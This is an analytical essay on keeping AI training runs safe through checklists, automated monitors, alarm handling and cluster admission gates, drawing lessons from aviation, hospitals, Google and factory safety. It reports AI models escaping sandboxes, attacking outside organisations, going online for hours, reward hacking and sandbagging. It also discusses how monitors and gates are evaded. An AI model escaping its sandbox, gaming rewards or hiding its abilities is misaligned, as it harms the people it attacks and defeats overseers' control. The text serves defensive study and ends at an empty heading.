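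The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a team at the Ministry of Defence completed a safety case for the Nimrod the year before the accident. They missed the best chance anyone had to find the danger. Haddon-Cave found that most of the people involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and they treated the safety case as documenting what they already believed. BAE Systems left more than 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, and its customer accepted the work. QinetiQ, an independent adviser, endorsed it without checking it properly.

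Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them short, easy to understand, and written by the people who operate the equipment. He suggested calling them "risk cases" so that writers would look for danger instead of trying to prove there was none.

OpenAI's guidelines deal with some of these failures. Requiring a dissenting report makes it somebody's job to doubt the conclusion, which was effectively nobody's job on the Nimrod. Requiring the documentation before a run continues also gives reviewers more leverage than they would have over an aircraft already in service. But the training team only has to respond to the dissent, and a hazard can stay open after a response, as hazards did in the Nimrod file. The dissenter also works for the same company and may share its assumptions, so the dissent is likely to be less independent than it looks.

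OpenAI's safety case for the September run also relied on the false assumption that the network was closed, and a more elaborate description of the sandbox would not have corrected it.

A written objection is also useless if managers ignore it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) describes emails that two employees sent to top executives months before OpenAI's models escaped from testing and attacked other organisations. Executives told them that testing had to go as fast as possible so the models could be released on time. The new guidelines would at least require the team to answer such a warning if it came from the person assigned to dissent on that run.

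In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety case programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to the company's oversight bodies that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes their account and accuses them of a "breach of trust", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right about the reasons for the dismissals, but if the fear is real, it would weaken dissenting reports either way, because a colleague who worries about their job can fill a report with minor objections and leave out the serious one.

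The company could publish how many runs its reviewers vetoed or changed. A fair number would suggest that the review had some effect. If reviewers approved everything for a year, the runs might all have been safe, or the reviewers might have stopped reading closely. Readers would then want to know how many dissenting reports had led to a change.

### How many runs a checklist can cover

Time is not the main obstacle to a launch checklist. In Copenhagen, the three phases together typically took about three minutes. If a checklist for a training run took five minutes, completing it for 5,000 runs would take about 417 hours, roughly a quarter of one person's working year, which a large AI company could easily staff.

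Reliability is a much tighter limit. For a safeguard where one omission is enough to do serious harm, such as a closed network, suppose the company will accept a 5% chance of any omission. It can then rely on a checklist for N runs, where (1 − p)^N = 0.95:

| Omission rate with the checklist | Runs before the chance of an omission reaches 5% |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5 |
| 0.1% | 51 |
| 0.01% | 513 |

Swain and Guttmann's best estimate was that people who correctly tick off a short list still miss each item 0.1% of the time, so even a conscientious team could protect only about 50 runs this way. At the omission rate filmed in Copenhagen, the team would be more likely than not to miss the item on the first run. A checklist can reasonably cover hundreds of runs or more if a few omissions do little harm, as with a capability test that the team can run on the next checkpoint. The company would still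 need to compare a sample of the answers with what happened.

Written safety cases become impractical sooner, because they take up senior people's time. If the chief scientist spent two hours on each of 5,000 runs, the reviews would take 10,000 hours, more than there are in a year. At that rate, a chief scientist who gave a tenth of a 1,700-hour working year to these reviews could cover 85 runs. Routine experiments could have a safety case only if one document covered a class of runs that share the same sandbox and monitoring.

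Checklists are most useful for questions that need human judgement. A person has to decide whether a new data source could contain hazardous material, whether a grader needs everything it receives, and who will answer alerts overnight. Software can check directly whether the network is closed, so asking a person to confirm it wastes their attention and makes them more likely to rush through the other items.

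A company can also ask the checklist's hard questions when somebody adds or changes an environment, instead of for every run. If 5,000 runs draw on 200 environments, people would answer the questions less often and have more time to think about each answer. But one careless answer would then affect every run that uses that environment, so a second person should test the environment without relying on the first person's form.

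## Automated checks and the people who answer them

An automated check can examine 5,000 runs with less human effort than a checklist takes for fifty, and it checks every run the same way. But somebody still has to read its report, believe it and act on it. Experience in hospitals and at Google suggests that people often don't, sometimes for good reasons.

### What software can check, and when

Before launch, software can read the configuration file and confirm that the network setting is closed, that the dataset is the filtered copy, and that somebody is on call for alerts. A correct file doesn't guarantee a correct run. A better check starts the sandbox and tries to reach an outside address from inside it, though a failed attempt shows only that one route is blocked.

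Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify the network configuration before every evaluation. Before they begin, they should also have the model try to escape from the sandbox, under close supervision and with no internet access. They should confirm that each challenge is solvable too, because a model given an impossible task often looks for some other way to complete it. A company could check an RL environment similarly by submitting a known correct solution and an empty answer. Something is wrong if the empty answer earns a reward or the correct one doesn't.

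During a run, software can monitor network traffic, commands, rewards and the model's internal activity. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and describes probes (small classifiers that read internal activity) that detect it in real time. Goodfire sells tools for inspecting models, so it has an interest in the result.

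If a check during training reduces the reward for flagged attempts, the model may learn to avoid the detector while it continues to misbehave. Anthropic modified the classifier it added to its higher-risk RL environments in August 2026 to avoid creating this incentive, but did not explain how. One way would be to alert a person without changing the reward, which would make the person's response more important.

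Software can search saved transcripts from past runs with detectors developed later, which is how OpenAI found that its graders had been reading the chain of thought. The search comes too late to protect those runs, but the company can use it to identify which models the fault affected.

### Testing whether a grader sees the chain of thought

Redwood Research's proposed test changes only the chain of thought in a saved attempt and checks whether the reward changes, but some rewards vary even when the input stays the same. A script that runs a set of tests on the model's code should return the same score every time, so one changed score is enough to prove that the scoring was exposed to the chain of thought. A language model acting as grader may give the same answer a 6 and then a 7, so a single change in its score could be chance.

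The tester first has to send the unaltered attempt to the grader several times to measure how much the score normally varies. The tester then replaces the chain of thought, keeps the answer and tool calls identical to the last character, and has the grader score the altered attempt the same number of times. The tester has to reuse the saved answer because a new one, written to go with the new reasoning, could change the score for legitimate reasons.

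Suppose a grader gives scores from 0 to 10, and repeated scores for the same attempt have a standard deviation s of 0.5. With k scores for each version, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of s√(2/k), which is 0.22 for k = 10. If the grader can't see the chain of thought, the difference will exceed 1.96 standard errors, or 0.44 points, about 5% of the time.

That threshold is too loose for a company with many environments. With 200 environments and no leaks, it would produce about ten false alarms. Raising it to 3.29 standard errors cuts the expected number to 0.2, but the test no longer flags differences smaller than 0.74 points. The tester can recover the lost sensitivity by averaging over 20 attempts from the same environment, which shrinks the standard error to 0.05 and the threshold to about 0.16 points. This takes 400 grader calls per environment, or 80,000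 for all 200, which is little work compared with a large RL run.

Averages can also hide an effect if the new reasoning raises some scores and lowers others, because the changes may cancel out. The tester should therefore also count the individual attempts whose scores changed more than expected.

### What the test misses

A grader that punishes only open admissions of cheating won't react when the tester swaps one bland chain of thought for another. The tester therefore has to try several kinds of replacement text, including reasoning that a grader would probably penalize, but can't try everything.

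The test also covers only the attempts it samples. Twenty ordinary attempts would almost certainly have missed Anthropic's smaller chain-of-thought error, which affected fewer than one episode in 10,000. A passing result is no longer valid once somebody changes the code.

A grader may receive the chain of thought but barely use it, so a test that looks for a change in score can miss that access. A simple additional test would put a unique nonsense word into the chain of thought and search the grader's exact input for it. This detects access even when the reasoning doesn't affect the score, but it fails if another program summarises the reasoning before passing it on. Each test can catch cases the other misses, so it makes sense to run both.

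Neither test detects the indirect pressure that rewarding a model's answers can put on its reasoning. An environment could pass both tests and still teach a model not to reveal its thoughts.

There are also results that software can't settle. If an environment deducts points for long attempts and the tester inserts a longer chain of thought, the reward will fall. A person has to decide whether that counts as a leak, because the company might or might not regard pressure towards shorter reasoning as harmless.

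### Anthropic's reviewers and OpenAI's half-hour rule

Since Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic has expanded its tools for catching bad behaviour learned in RL from a few classifiers to automated review of every environment. But people decide whether its flags are correct, and when reviewers wrongly dismissed some as false positives, flawed environments stayed in training longer than necessary.

Anthropic hasn't published how many flags its reviewers dismissed, or how many of those dismissals were wrong. Without these numbers, outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers were careless, overworked, or responding sensibly to a detector that mostly raised false alarms.

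Under OpenAI's rules of August 2026, staff should pause an activity after a likely breach of a critical security boundary unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The automated investigators look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring flags a concern, so a dangerous run could continue for an hour after that first flag even if OpenAI meets both time limits.

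In practice, pausing a run has taken longer than the rule allows. When the rule was about a month old, an agent got online from its training sandbox and ran for two and a half hours (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*). Reaching the live internet presumably counted as a breach of a critical boundary, so somebody should have paused the run about two hours earlier.

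The rules cover evaluations with tools as well as RL training. The monitoring adds an overhead of roughly 20%, but only to the inference (the generation of model output) that OpenAI monitors. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the company won't pass this cost on to customers and hasn't disclosed how much of its total compute it monitors. If it monitored a tenth of its inference, the overhead would be 2% of the total, and if it monitored half, the overhead would be 10%. At 10%, OpenAI would be much more tempted to narrow the coverage.

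OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes four automated layers that run in sequence before any human responds: probes, a reviewer model, an investigative agent, and a further automated investigation. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and attacks the monitoring itself to find weaknesses.

Such tests are necessary because ordinary use reveals false alarms much more readily than misses. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI acknowledges it cannot yet confidently measure how often its monitoring misses misbehaviour in open-ended real-world traffic. A low number of alerts could mean that the models behave well or that the monitor fails to detect misbehaviour.

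### Why most flags can be false

A detector with low error rates can still raise mostly false alarms when few runs are faulty. Suppose a company checks 5,000 runs, of which 50 (1%) are faulty. Its detector flags 95% of the faulty runs and wrongly flags 5% of the 4,950 sound ones. On average, it will correctly flag 47.5 runs and raise 247.5 false alarms, so only about 16% of its flags are correct.

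The result depends heavily on how common faults are:

| Share of runs that are faulty | False-alarm rate | Real faults flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 475 | 225 | 68% |
| 1% | 5% | 47.5 | 247.5 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 4.75 | about 250 | 2% |
| 1% | 1% | 47.5 | 49.5 | 49% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 47.5 | about 5 | 91% |

A detector's flags become less reliable after a successful clean-up. If a company reduces its fault rate from 10% to 1%, the share of the same detector's flags that are real falls from about two-thirds to about one-sixth. Reviewers who have just finished a month of repairs will then find that most of the flags they check are false alarms, and may start dismissing them without much thought. Raising the detection rate from 95% to 99% hardly helps, increasing the share of real flags only from 16% to 17%.

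The 5% false-alarm rate is plausible. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) tested language models, including GPT-6 Astra and Opus 4.8, as auditors on logs of AI agents that METR's human reviewers had labelled. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the best auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging (hiding one's abilities). The sandbagging cases were mostly artificial. Researchers had typically told a model to sabotage its task and then edited those instructions out of its reasoning, so natural cases may be harder or easier to spot. Two other models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to do the auditing, which a company would want to discover before relying on them.

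OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* summarises the burden as 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, so 40% of flags would be real. The proportion for training runs could be much lower if few of the runs are faulty.

Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are not yet suitable where a company has to catch nearly every case, but are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. The true fault rate r is (f − a)/(d − a), where f is the share of runs flagged, a is the false-alarm rate and d is the detection rate. In the example, 295 flags from 5,000 runs make f equal to 5.9%, and the formula recovers the true fault rate of 1% even though most individual flags are wrong. This requires an accurate value of a. If the false-alarm rate were really 5.5%, the formula would give a fault rate below 0.5% for the same 295 flags.

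### How people respond to unreliable alarms

People respond less often to alarms that have often been false. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, gave students a demanding task interrupted by alarms, some of them false. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be real. If reviewers at an AI company acted on a random 16% of flags, they would catch about eight of the 50 faulty runs, even though the software had flagged 47 or 48 of them. Real reviewers look at the evidence before they decide, so they should do considerably better.

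Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, duplicate drugs and dangerous combinations. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of such alerts in the studies it reviewed.

But some overrides are correct. Nanji and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, examined more than 157,000 alerts, of which clinicians had overridden 52.6%. They judged 53% of the overrides appropriate, so by their estimate clinicians wrongly overrode about a quarter of all alerts. The appropriate share ranged from 92% for allergy alerts to 12% for advice about patients with poor kidney function. A hospital that knew only its overall override rate might have wasted doctors' time by urging them to take allergy alerts more seriously, and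 missed the kidney problem.

An AI company could make the same mistake by using a single dismissal rate for all its checks. It would learn more by having a second person re-examine a sample of dismissed flags of each type.

### Barcodes on patients and on doorframes

In many hospitals, a nurse scans a barcode on the patient's wristband and another on the drug, and software warns the nurse if they don't match the doctor's order. Poon and colleagues (2010), in *Effect of Bar-Code Technology on the Safety of Medication Administration*, had observers watch more than 14,000 doses at a large US hospital, on units with and without the system. Errors other than wrong timing fell from 11.5% without the system to 6.8% with it, and errors that could have harmed the patient fell from 3.1% to 1.6%.

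This is good evidence that an automated check can work in a routine that people repeat all day, because observers recorded the errors directly instead of relying on nurses to report them. However, the units did not get the system in random order, and errors were still common at 6.8%. The barcodes also came with an electronic medication record, which eliminated the copying errors that had affected 6.1% of orders.

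*Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel et al., 2008) helps explain how errors get past these systems. It identifies 15 kinds of workaround in a study of five hospitals. Some nurses stuck copies of patients' barcodes to carts, doorframes or their own belts so that they could scan a patient without going to the bedside. Nurses overrode alerts for 10.3% of the medications they charted.

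The software then confirmed that the drug matched the barcode on the doorframe, so its records would show no error even if the nurse gave the drug to the person in the next bed. An engineer can defeat a launch check in a similar way, for instance by testing a clean copy of an environment and then training on a modified one. To prevent this, the check has to examine the environment that the run will load.

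Koppel and colleagues also found 31 causes of workarounds, many of them mundane, such as smudged labels, chewed wristbands, dead batteries and poor wireless coverage. A nurse with a sick patient and a broken scanner will give the drug anyway. If a launch check crashes, takes an hour or rejects valid configurations, engineers will work around it too, and reprimanding them won't fix the check.

### Trusting a check too much

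False alarms teach people to ignore a check, but people can also rely too much on a check that is usually right. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed research showing that people who supervise a reliable automated system watch it less closely when other tasks compete for their attention, so they miss its failures. When a system gives advice, people also tend to overlook problems it doesn't mention and to follow its wrong recommendations.

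Both experts and beginners trusted automation too much. Practice alone did not cure their inattention, and neither training, instructions nor working in a team stopped people from deferring to bad advice. Much of this evidence comes from simulated cockpits and control rooms, so it doesn't show how often an engineer would overlook a faulty run. But an engineer with several experiments in progress is in the situation where the review found people most complacent.

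One system can have both problems. In the earlier example, reviewers may dismiss real flags because most flags are false, while nobody looks at the unflagged runs because the check has passed them. On average, 2.5 of those unflagged runs are faulty. To find out whether the detector misses more than that, somebody has to examine some of them.

Using another AI model to review the flags still leaves a risk of misplaced trust. When METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face, it had about 1,300 transcripts, some millions of tokens long, and spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis. Hall and Thompson quote METR's warning that GPT-5.6 Sol "would often uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" it was reviewing. METR also acknowledged that its analysis agents may have made errors that nobody caught. Uncritical review is especially unhelpful if the agent believes that the internet it is attacking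 is a simulation, because the reviewer could accept that belief too.

### Reducing false alarms

A second check can remove most false alarms before a person sees them. If the 295 flags go to another detector with the same 95% detection and 5% false-alarm rates, and the two detectors make errors independently, about 45 real faults and 12 false alarms remain, so 78% of the remaining flags are real. The second detector also misses two or three more faults. This filtering is the appeal of OpenAI's layers, but the figures depend on the errors being independent. Two models that read the same transcript may both flag the same harmless command, or both miss a real fault because the transcript contains a plausible excuse for it.

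Google has had to solve a similar problem with static analysis, software that looks for bugs in code without running it. Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues (2018) described its early failures in *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*. Google first put warnings on a separate dashboard, which few developers used because it wasn't part of their normal work. In a company-wide effort in 2009, engineers reviewed 3,954 warnings and filed bug reports for 44% of them, but fixed only 16%, evidently because other work took priority.

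Google's later system, Tricorder, shows warnings during code review, while the author is still working on the change. Developers can click "Not useful" on a warning, and Google may switch off a check that annoys too many of them. Google aims for fewer than 10% "effective false positives", meaning warnings that developers see and do nothing about. Timing seems to affect how people judge a warning. Developers thought 74% of the problems reported while they were compiling code were real, compared with 21% of those found in code they had already submitted.

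The lesson about timing should apply to RL environments. An owner who gets a flag while editing an environment still remembers how the grader works and can fix it before any run depends on it. If the flag comes a month later, the owner has to interrupt other work to deal with it, and other people's runs may be delayed.

Google's 10% target is harder for an AI company to meet. With 1% of runs faulty and 95% detection, the company would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%, fifty times lower than in the example. Google can meet the target partly by dropping noisy checks, because code review and testing may still catch the bugs. An AI company can't simply drop a noisy check for open networks if one open network can cause serious harm.

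Google's definition would also be dangerous for safety checks. It counts a correct warning as a false positive if developers ignore it, which makes sense for a tool meant to help them. But if Anthropic had measured its detectors that way, every flag that reviewers wrongly dismissed would have counted against the detector that raised it. Engineers might then have tuned the detectors to stop reporting the faults that reviewers were missing.

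Sorting alerts by severity can make false alarms more tolerable without silencing any check. Paterno and colleagues (2009), in *Tiering Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates*, compared two hospitals. Clinicians accepted 29% of the alerts at the hospital that sorted them by severity and 10% at the hospital that didn't. The hospitals may have differed in other ways, and even 29% is low. Still, an AI company has little reason to put alerts about a possible open network in the same queue as alerts about a badly worded task.

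### Making flags harder to dismiss

Anthropic is responding to the wrong dismissals by tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag, and expects to work more closely with environment owners to make its detectors more precise. Stricter criteria take reviewers more time. Suppose reviewers spend 15 minutes on each of the 295 flags and wrongly dismiss 20% of the real ones. They would dismiss 9.5 faulty runs, almost four times as many as the software misses. If stricter criteria raise the time to two hours per flag and cut wrong dismissals to 5%, reviewers would catch about seven more faulty runs but spend 516 more hours, or roughly 72 hours for each additional fault.

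A 72-hour wait is well justified for an open network, but probably not for a slightly ambiguous task. Sound environments also sit unused while they await a ruling. Owners will press for faster decisions, and some may build environments that avoid triggering the detector without being any safer. If the queue gets long enough, managers may quietly exempt whole categories, which amounts to dismissing alerts without counting them.

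A company can check whether stricter criteria work by planting environments with known faults in the review queue and removing them before they reach a training run, much as airport security inserts images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. The planted faults measure how often reviewers dismiss real faults, and may also keep reviewers alert. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* that people missed 30% of targets when 1% of images contained one, but 7% when half did. Adding 50 planted faults to the 295 flags would raise the share of real faults in the queue from 16% to 28%.

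Requiring less certainty also helps when a repair is quick. Closing a network port takes minutes, so a reviewer who spends two hours proving that the port was harmless has wasted most of that time. The owner can close it and run the check again. For a few faults like this one, nobody needs to review the flag, because software can block the run until the fault is fixed.

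## Enforcement by infrastructure

When software blocks a run until somebody closes its network connection, the safeguard no longer depends on anyone reading a report. Specialists in factory safety have preferred this kind of protection for decades. They rank protective measures in a "hierarchy of controls", which puts the measures that depend least on people's behaviour at the top:

| Level | In a factory | For a training run |
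|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Stop using a toxic solvent | Run the experiment without tools |
| Substitution | Use a less toxic solvent | Give the model a stored copy of the web |
| Engineering controls | Enclose and ventilate the process | Cut the cluster off from the internet |
| Administrative controls | Train workers and write procedures | Require a launch checklist |
| Personal protective equipment | Wear a respirator | No close equivalent |

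The last two levels rank lowest because they depend on each worker doing the right thing every time. A German version has only three levels: technical measures first, then organisational, then personal ones such as training. The industrial company Hoffmeier Industrieanlagen (2018) recommends this order for dealing with workers who tamper with machine guards.

Enforcement by infrastructure is mostly an engineering control. The hierarchy of controls is a rough guide to how much each measure depends on individuals, and it doesn't guarantee that a particular barrier works. For example, the steam sterilisers behind the 1954 typhus infections were engineering controls.

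### How a cluster can reject a job

A gate that every training job has to pass needs several parts, starting with a required specification. Each job's specification follows a fixed format and lists the model, the dataset version, the environments, the sandbox, any network destinations and the person on call. Software can reject a specification with a blank field, but it can't reliably catch omissions in a free-form configuration file, where a missing line might be deliberate.

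Before the cluster assigns machines to a job, a program called an admission controller compares the job's description with the company's policy. It can compare cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the files, to confirm that an environment is the version somebody reviewed. This prevents an engineer from checking a clean copy and then training on a modified one by mistake.

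Kubernetes, the system that runs OpenAI's research cluster, will by default fetch and run whatever software package a job names, whether or not anyone reviewed it, according to Block's *Kube Policies BinauthZ*. Companies have to add a check themselves. Block, a payments company, wrote an extension that verifies the package's signatures first. Google Cloud's *Deploy only what you trust* says the check belongs at launch because somebody in a hurry could skip earlier tests.

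The gate also has to control something the job needs. If the cluster issues credentials for the model's weights and the training data only to approved jobs, a job that starts some other way can't load the model.

The cluster blocks network access by default and opens only the destinations in the approved specification. A researcher who forgets the network setting therefore gets a closed network, which fixes the lopsided feedback that lets open connections persist.

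Designers have to decide what happens when the admission controller breaks. Suppose it is down 0.1% of the time, or about nine hours a year. If it fails closed, nobody can launch a run during those hours. If it fails open, about five of 5,000 runs spread evenly over the year start unchecked, as many as a careful team checking by hand would miss at an omission rate of 0.1%.

### Google's gate

Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes such a gate, which the company has used for years to stop any employee acting alone from running unreviewed code that can reach users' data. Borg assigns hundreds of thousands of jobs to Google's machines. The people responsible for each service write its policy, and changing the policy requires a code review.

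An engineer's code needs approval from at least one colleague. An isolated build system then turns the code into a program and signs a record of the program's sources and hash. When somebody submits a job, Borg's central controller checks it against the service's policy. Only jobs that comply receive the certificate they need to identify themselves to other services. The check applies even if the person submitting the job has permission to launch it. By default it covers configuration settings as well as code, so nobody can change a setting at the last minute without review.

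Google rechecks jobs at least once a day in case the policy has changed since launch. AI companies need this too, because a job launched the day before OpenAI tightened its monitoring rules for Astra in August 2026 would have passed under the old rules. But Google's recheck only notifies the service's owners, so somebody still has to respond.

In an emergency, Google's developers can override the gate by giving a written justification. The system logs the job, keeps a reference to a snapshot of its code, and alerts the central security team and the service's owners. Developers can use the same override if the gate itself breaks. Google allows this because restoring a failed service comes first, which makes sense when users are waiting for it. A training experiment can usually wait, so an AI company has less need for an override.

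The precedent is weaker because Google makes exceptions for work much like the experiments an AI company would want to put behind a gate. Google says that human review before every deployment doesn't suit iterative development of machine learning code, and it uses other controls there. It also lets development jobs without access to sensitive data run under looser rules. An AI company could avoid this problem by keeping only the sandbox, the network and the way graders receive their input fixed, and letting researchers change everything else without review.

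Google (2019) credits the gate with reducing insider risk and making its systems more uniform, but gives no before-and-after figures. Lees and Chuvakin (2025) describe it as still in use six years later, so Google's engineers have at least tolerated it. The gate was also easier to introduce at Google because most teams already shared one code repository, one review process and one build system. Google first recruited volunteers who would benefit from the gate, and took their feedback before making it mandatory.

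### Making a mistake impossible to write

Google has changed its programming tools so that developers can't easily write some kinds of security bugs. One example is SQL injection, in which an attacker types text into a form and the program treats it as part of a database command. The traditional remedy was to teach developers to clean up such text every time they used it. Christoph Kern (2024), in *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety*, argues that this can't work in a large program, because even experts make mistakes when hundreds of places require the same care.

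Google changed the database interface instead, so that it accepts commands only as a special type of value and not as ordinary text. Developers have to build that value from trusted sources, such as text written into the program itself. If a developer tries to pass a user's text as a command, the program won't compile.

Google used the same approach against cross-site scripting, in which an attacker runs malicious code in another person's web page. Around 2014, Google found tens of these bugs a year in each large application such as Gmail. Ten years later, according to Kern, the number was in the low single digits across all the applications built on its safer frameworks. A small team maintains the tools for many thousands of developers.

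These counts come from Google itself and include only the bugs that somebody found, and there was no comparison group. But the drop is very large. A general improvement in web security probably doesn't explain it, since cross-site scripting still ranked second in a 2023 industry list of the most dangerous software weaknesses.

An AI company could treat the chain of thought in the same way. Its graders would accept only a special type of transcript. Only one shared function could create that type, and it would remove the reasoning first. Someone building a new environment would no longer have to remember to strip the chain of thought, because the grader would reject the original transcript. *Safe Coding* (2025), a later paper on Google's approach, attributes many bugs to hidden assumptions that depend on distant parts of a program. An environment builder who doesn't know what the reward code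 receives is relying on the same kind of assumption.

The shared function can remove only reasoning that it recognises. If a model includes reasoning in its answer, the grader will still see that reasoning, and removing it would change the answer the grader has to score.

### Anthropic's specification and network block

Anthropic moved towards this kind of enforcement when it overhauled its RL code in April 2026. Rewards and environments must now follow an agreed specification, and Anthropic added technical measures to make accidental training on the chain of thought less likely. Environments repaired during the freeze also needed a new certification.

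Certifying environments takes much less work than reviewing every run, since many runs share the same environments. But the gate can check only whether an environment has a certificate. If a reviewer wrongly dismissed a warning before granting the certificate, every run that uses that environment will still pass the gate.

Anthropic began a company-wide security effort in the same month. Its computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default, and internal services must verify each other's identity before they communicate. Anthropic also retired old infrastructure configurations and reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data. For this effort, it reassigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work.

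A block on Anthropic's own clusters could not protect tests in a partner's environment, where Claude gained access to real systems. Anthropic acknowledges that its security work had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations. For its own cybersecurity evaluations, it has since added a classifier that blocks a command before it runs if the model appears to be escaping its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet. The classifier then ends the task and alerts a person. This is faster than waiting for a reviewer, but the block is only as reliable as the classifier, whereas a closed network does not depend on one.

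### Control Room

OpenAI's Control Room can stop a job after it has started. A stop order marks the job's identification number. The inference engine, the software that runs the model, checks each job's permission before it produces more output. An RL run can't continue for long without new output, because it trains the model on the model's own attempts.

The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache, according to 凤凰网. The cache stores recent permissions so that the system doesn't have to look them up each time, and a job can continue on a stored permission for a short while after the stop order. If each permission lasted 35 seconds, an order given at a random moment would take effect after 17.5 seconds on average. Renewing permissions every second would almost eliminate the delay but require 35 times as many lookups. OpenAI is working to shorten the delay and wants stops to become immediate.

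The 35 seconds start only when a person or a monitor decides to intervene. When OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed in September 2026, a working Control Room triggered by the alert could still have let the model continue for up to about 16 minutes after it gained access. That would have been far better than two and a half hours, but still long enough for a capable model to do damage.

According to OpenAI, stop orders reach every research workload, including data processing, but the fail-closed rule covers only jobs that use frontier models. In November 2026 OpenAI was still extending the rule to other research jobs. The rule also applies if somebody switches Control Room off or tampers with it. Customer products run on a separate, more centralised system with its own emergency procedures.

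Failing closed is especially valuable here because an attacker, or a model that had escaped its sandbox, might disable Control Room just when OpenAI would most need to stop the model. Outages could therefore coincide with dangerous runs more often than they would by chance.

### A drug order that doctors could hardly override

Hospitals have tried blocking dangerous prescriptions instead of warning about them. Warfarin prevents blood clots, but the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole can strengthen its effect so much that a patient bleeds. Strom and colleagues (2010) tested a "nearly hard stop" on ordering the two together by randomly assigning 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals to work with the block or continue usual practice.

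The block had a large effect. After 57% of the alerts, clinicians in the blocked group did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, compared with 14% in the other group. But the researchers stopped the trial early because the block delayed treatment for four patients. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, calls the delays clinically important and notes that the patients needed immediate treatment.

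Four delays among 194 alerts is about 2%. The trial was too small to show how many bleeds the block prevented, so it doesn't establish that the block did more harm than good. It does show that a rule can be right in most cases and dangerous in a few, and that the software couldn't distinguish between them. Almost all the studies in the review found that alerts improved prescribing. Results for patients were also generally good, with one exception: surgical infections rose after a hospital introduced an alert to shorten antibiotic treatment around heart surgery. That rule may have been wrong, in which case better compliance would have made things worse.

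AI companies can tolerate more wrongful refusals than hospitals can, because most training runs can wait a day. If a gate wrongly rejected 2% of 5,000 runs, 100 would need exceptions. Delaying each by a day would add up to 100 days of waiting, which a large company could accept to keep its network closed.

Some blocked work is urgent or improves safety, though. After its models attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped frontier models from generating output in research jobs that could execute code or use tools with possible internet access, then examined the workloads one by one. On August 18, OpenAI reported that many Astra workloads were still paused until staff could move them to more secure environments, and that this greatly hindered its research. It was moving safety and alignment work first, so the block had also delayed some of the research intended to make Astra safer.

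### Why workers bypass machine guards

Factory machines often have an interlock that prevents them from running while a guard is open. German accident investigators kept finding that workers had deliberately disabled such devices, but nobody had a reliable estimate of how often. *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) used 940 questionnaires to estimate that workers in metalworking companies bypassed about 37% of protective devices, permanently or some of the time.

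The problem had persisted when the German accident insurers asked workplace safety specialists about it again between 2019 and 2022. According to EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), they estimated that people tampered with more than a quarter of machines, and they linked the tampering, which managers mostly tolerated, to about 10,000 injuries a year.

These figures can't show whether tampering became less common, because the first covers devices in one industry and the second covers machines in many. According to DGUV, the insurers' umbrella organisation, the later survey reached its 839 participants through trade fairs, seminars, magazines and social media. People who had seen tampering may have been more willing to answer. Even if the true share were half as large, the interlocks would be much less reliable than their place in the hierarchy of controls suggests.

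Hofmann (2022), in *Playing Dangerously with Fire*, attributes most tampering to poor design of the machine's protection. A guard that suits normal production can make it difficult or impossible to set up the machine, clean it or find a fault, so workers come to see it as harassment. Hoffmeier Industrieanlagen mentions missing or unsuitable operating modes. For example, someone adjusting a machine might need to watch it move slowly with the guard open, but the machine runs only at full production speed. Adding a slow mode would remove this reason for tampering, which more training would not.

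The 2006 report therefore addressed its recommendations to manufacturers, safety-system designers and standards writers as well as to operators and their managers.

Debugging is the closest equivalent in machine learning. When a run crashes, the researcher wants to change a few lines, install a missing package and try again within minutes. If the gate allows only fully certified production runs, the researcher will look for a way around it. The company could offer an approved debugging mode with a small model, a closed network and an internal copy of common software packages. It should also measure how long launches take through the gate, because longer delays give people more reason to seek exemptions.

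A safety gate is harder to bypass on a cluster than on a factory floor. A machine's operator stands next to its interlock all day, whereas a researcher normally has no access to the admission controller and so needs a privileged colleague, a formal exception or another place to run the job. But the German finding about managers still applies, because managers decide whether those workarounds exist.

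### Questions a gate can't answer

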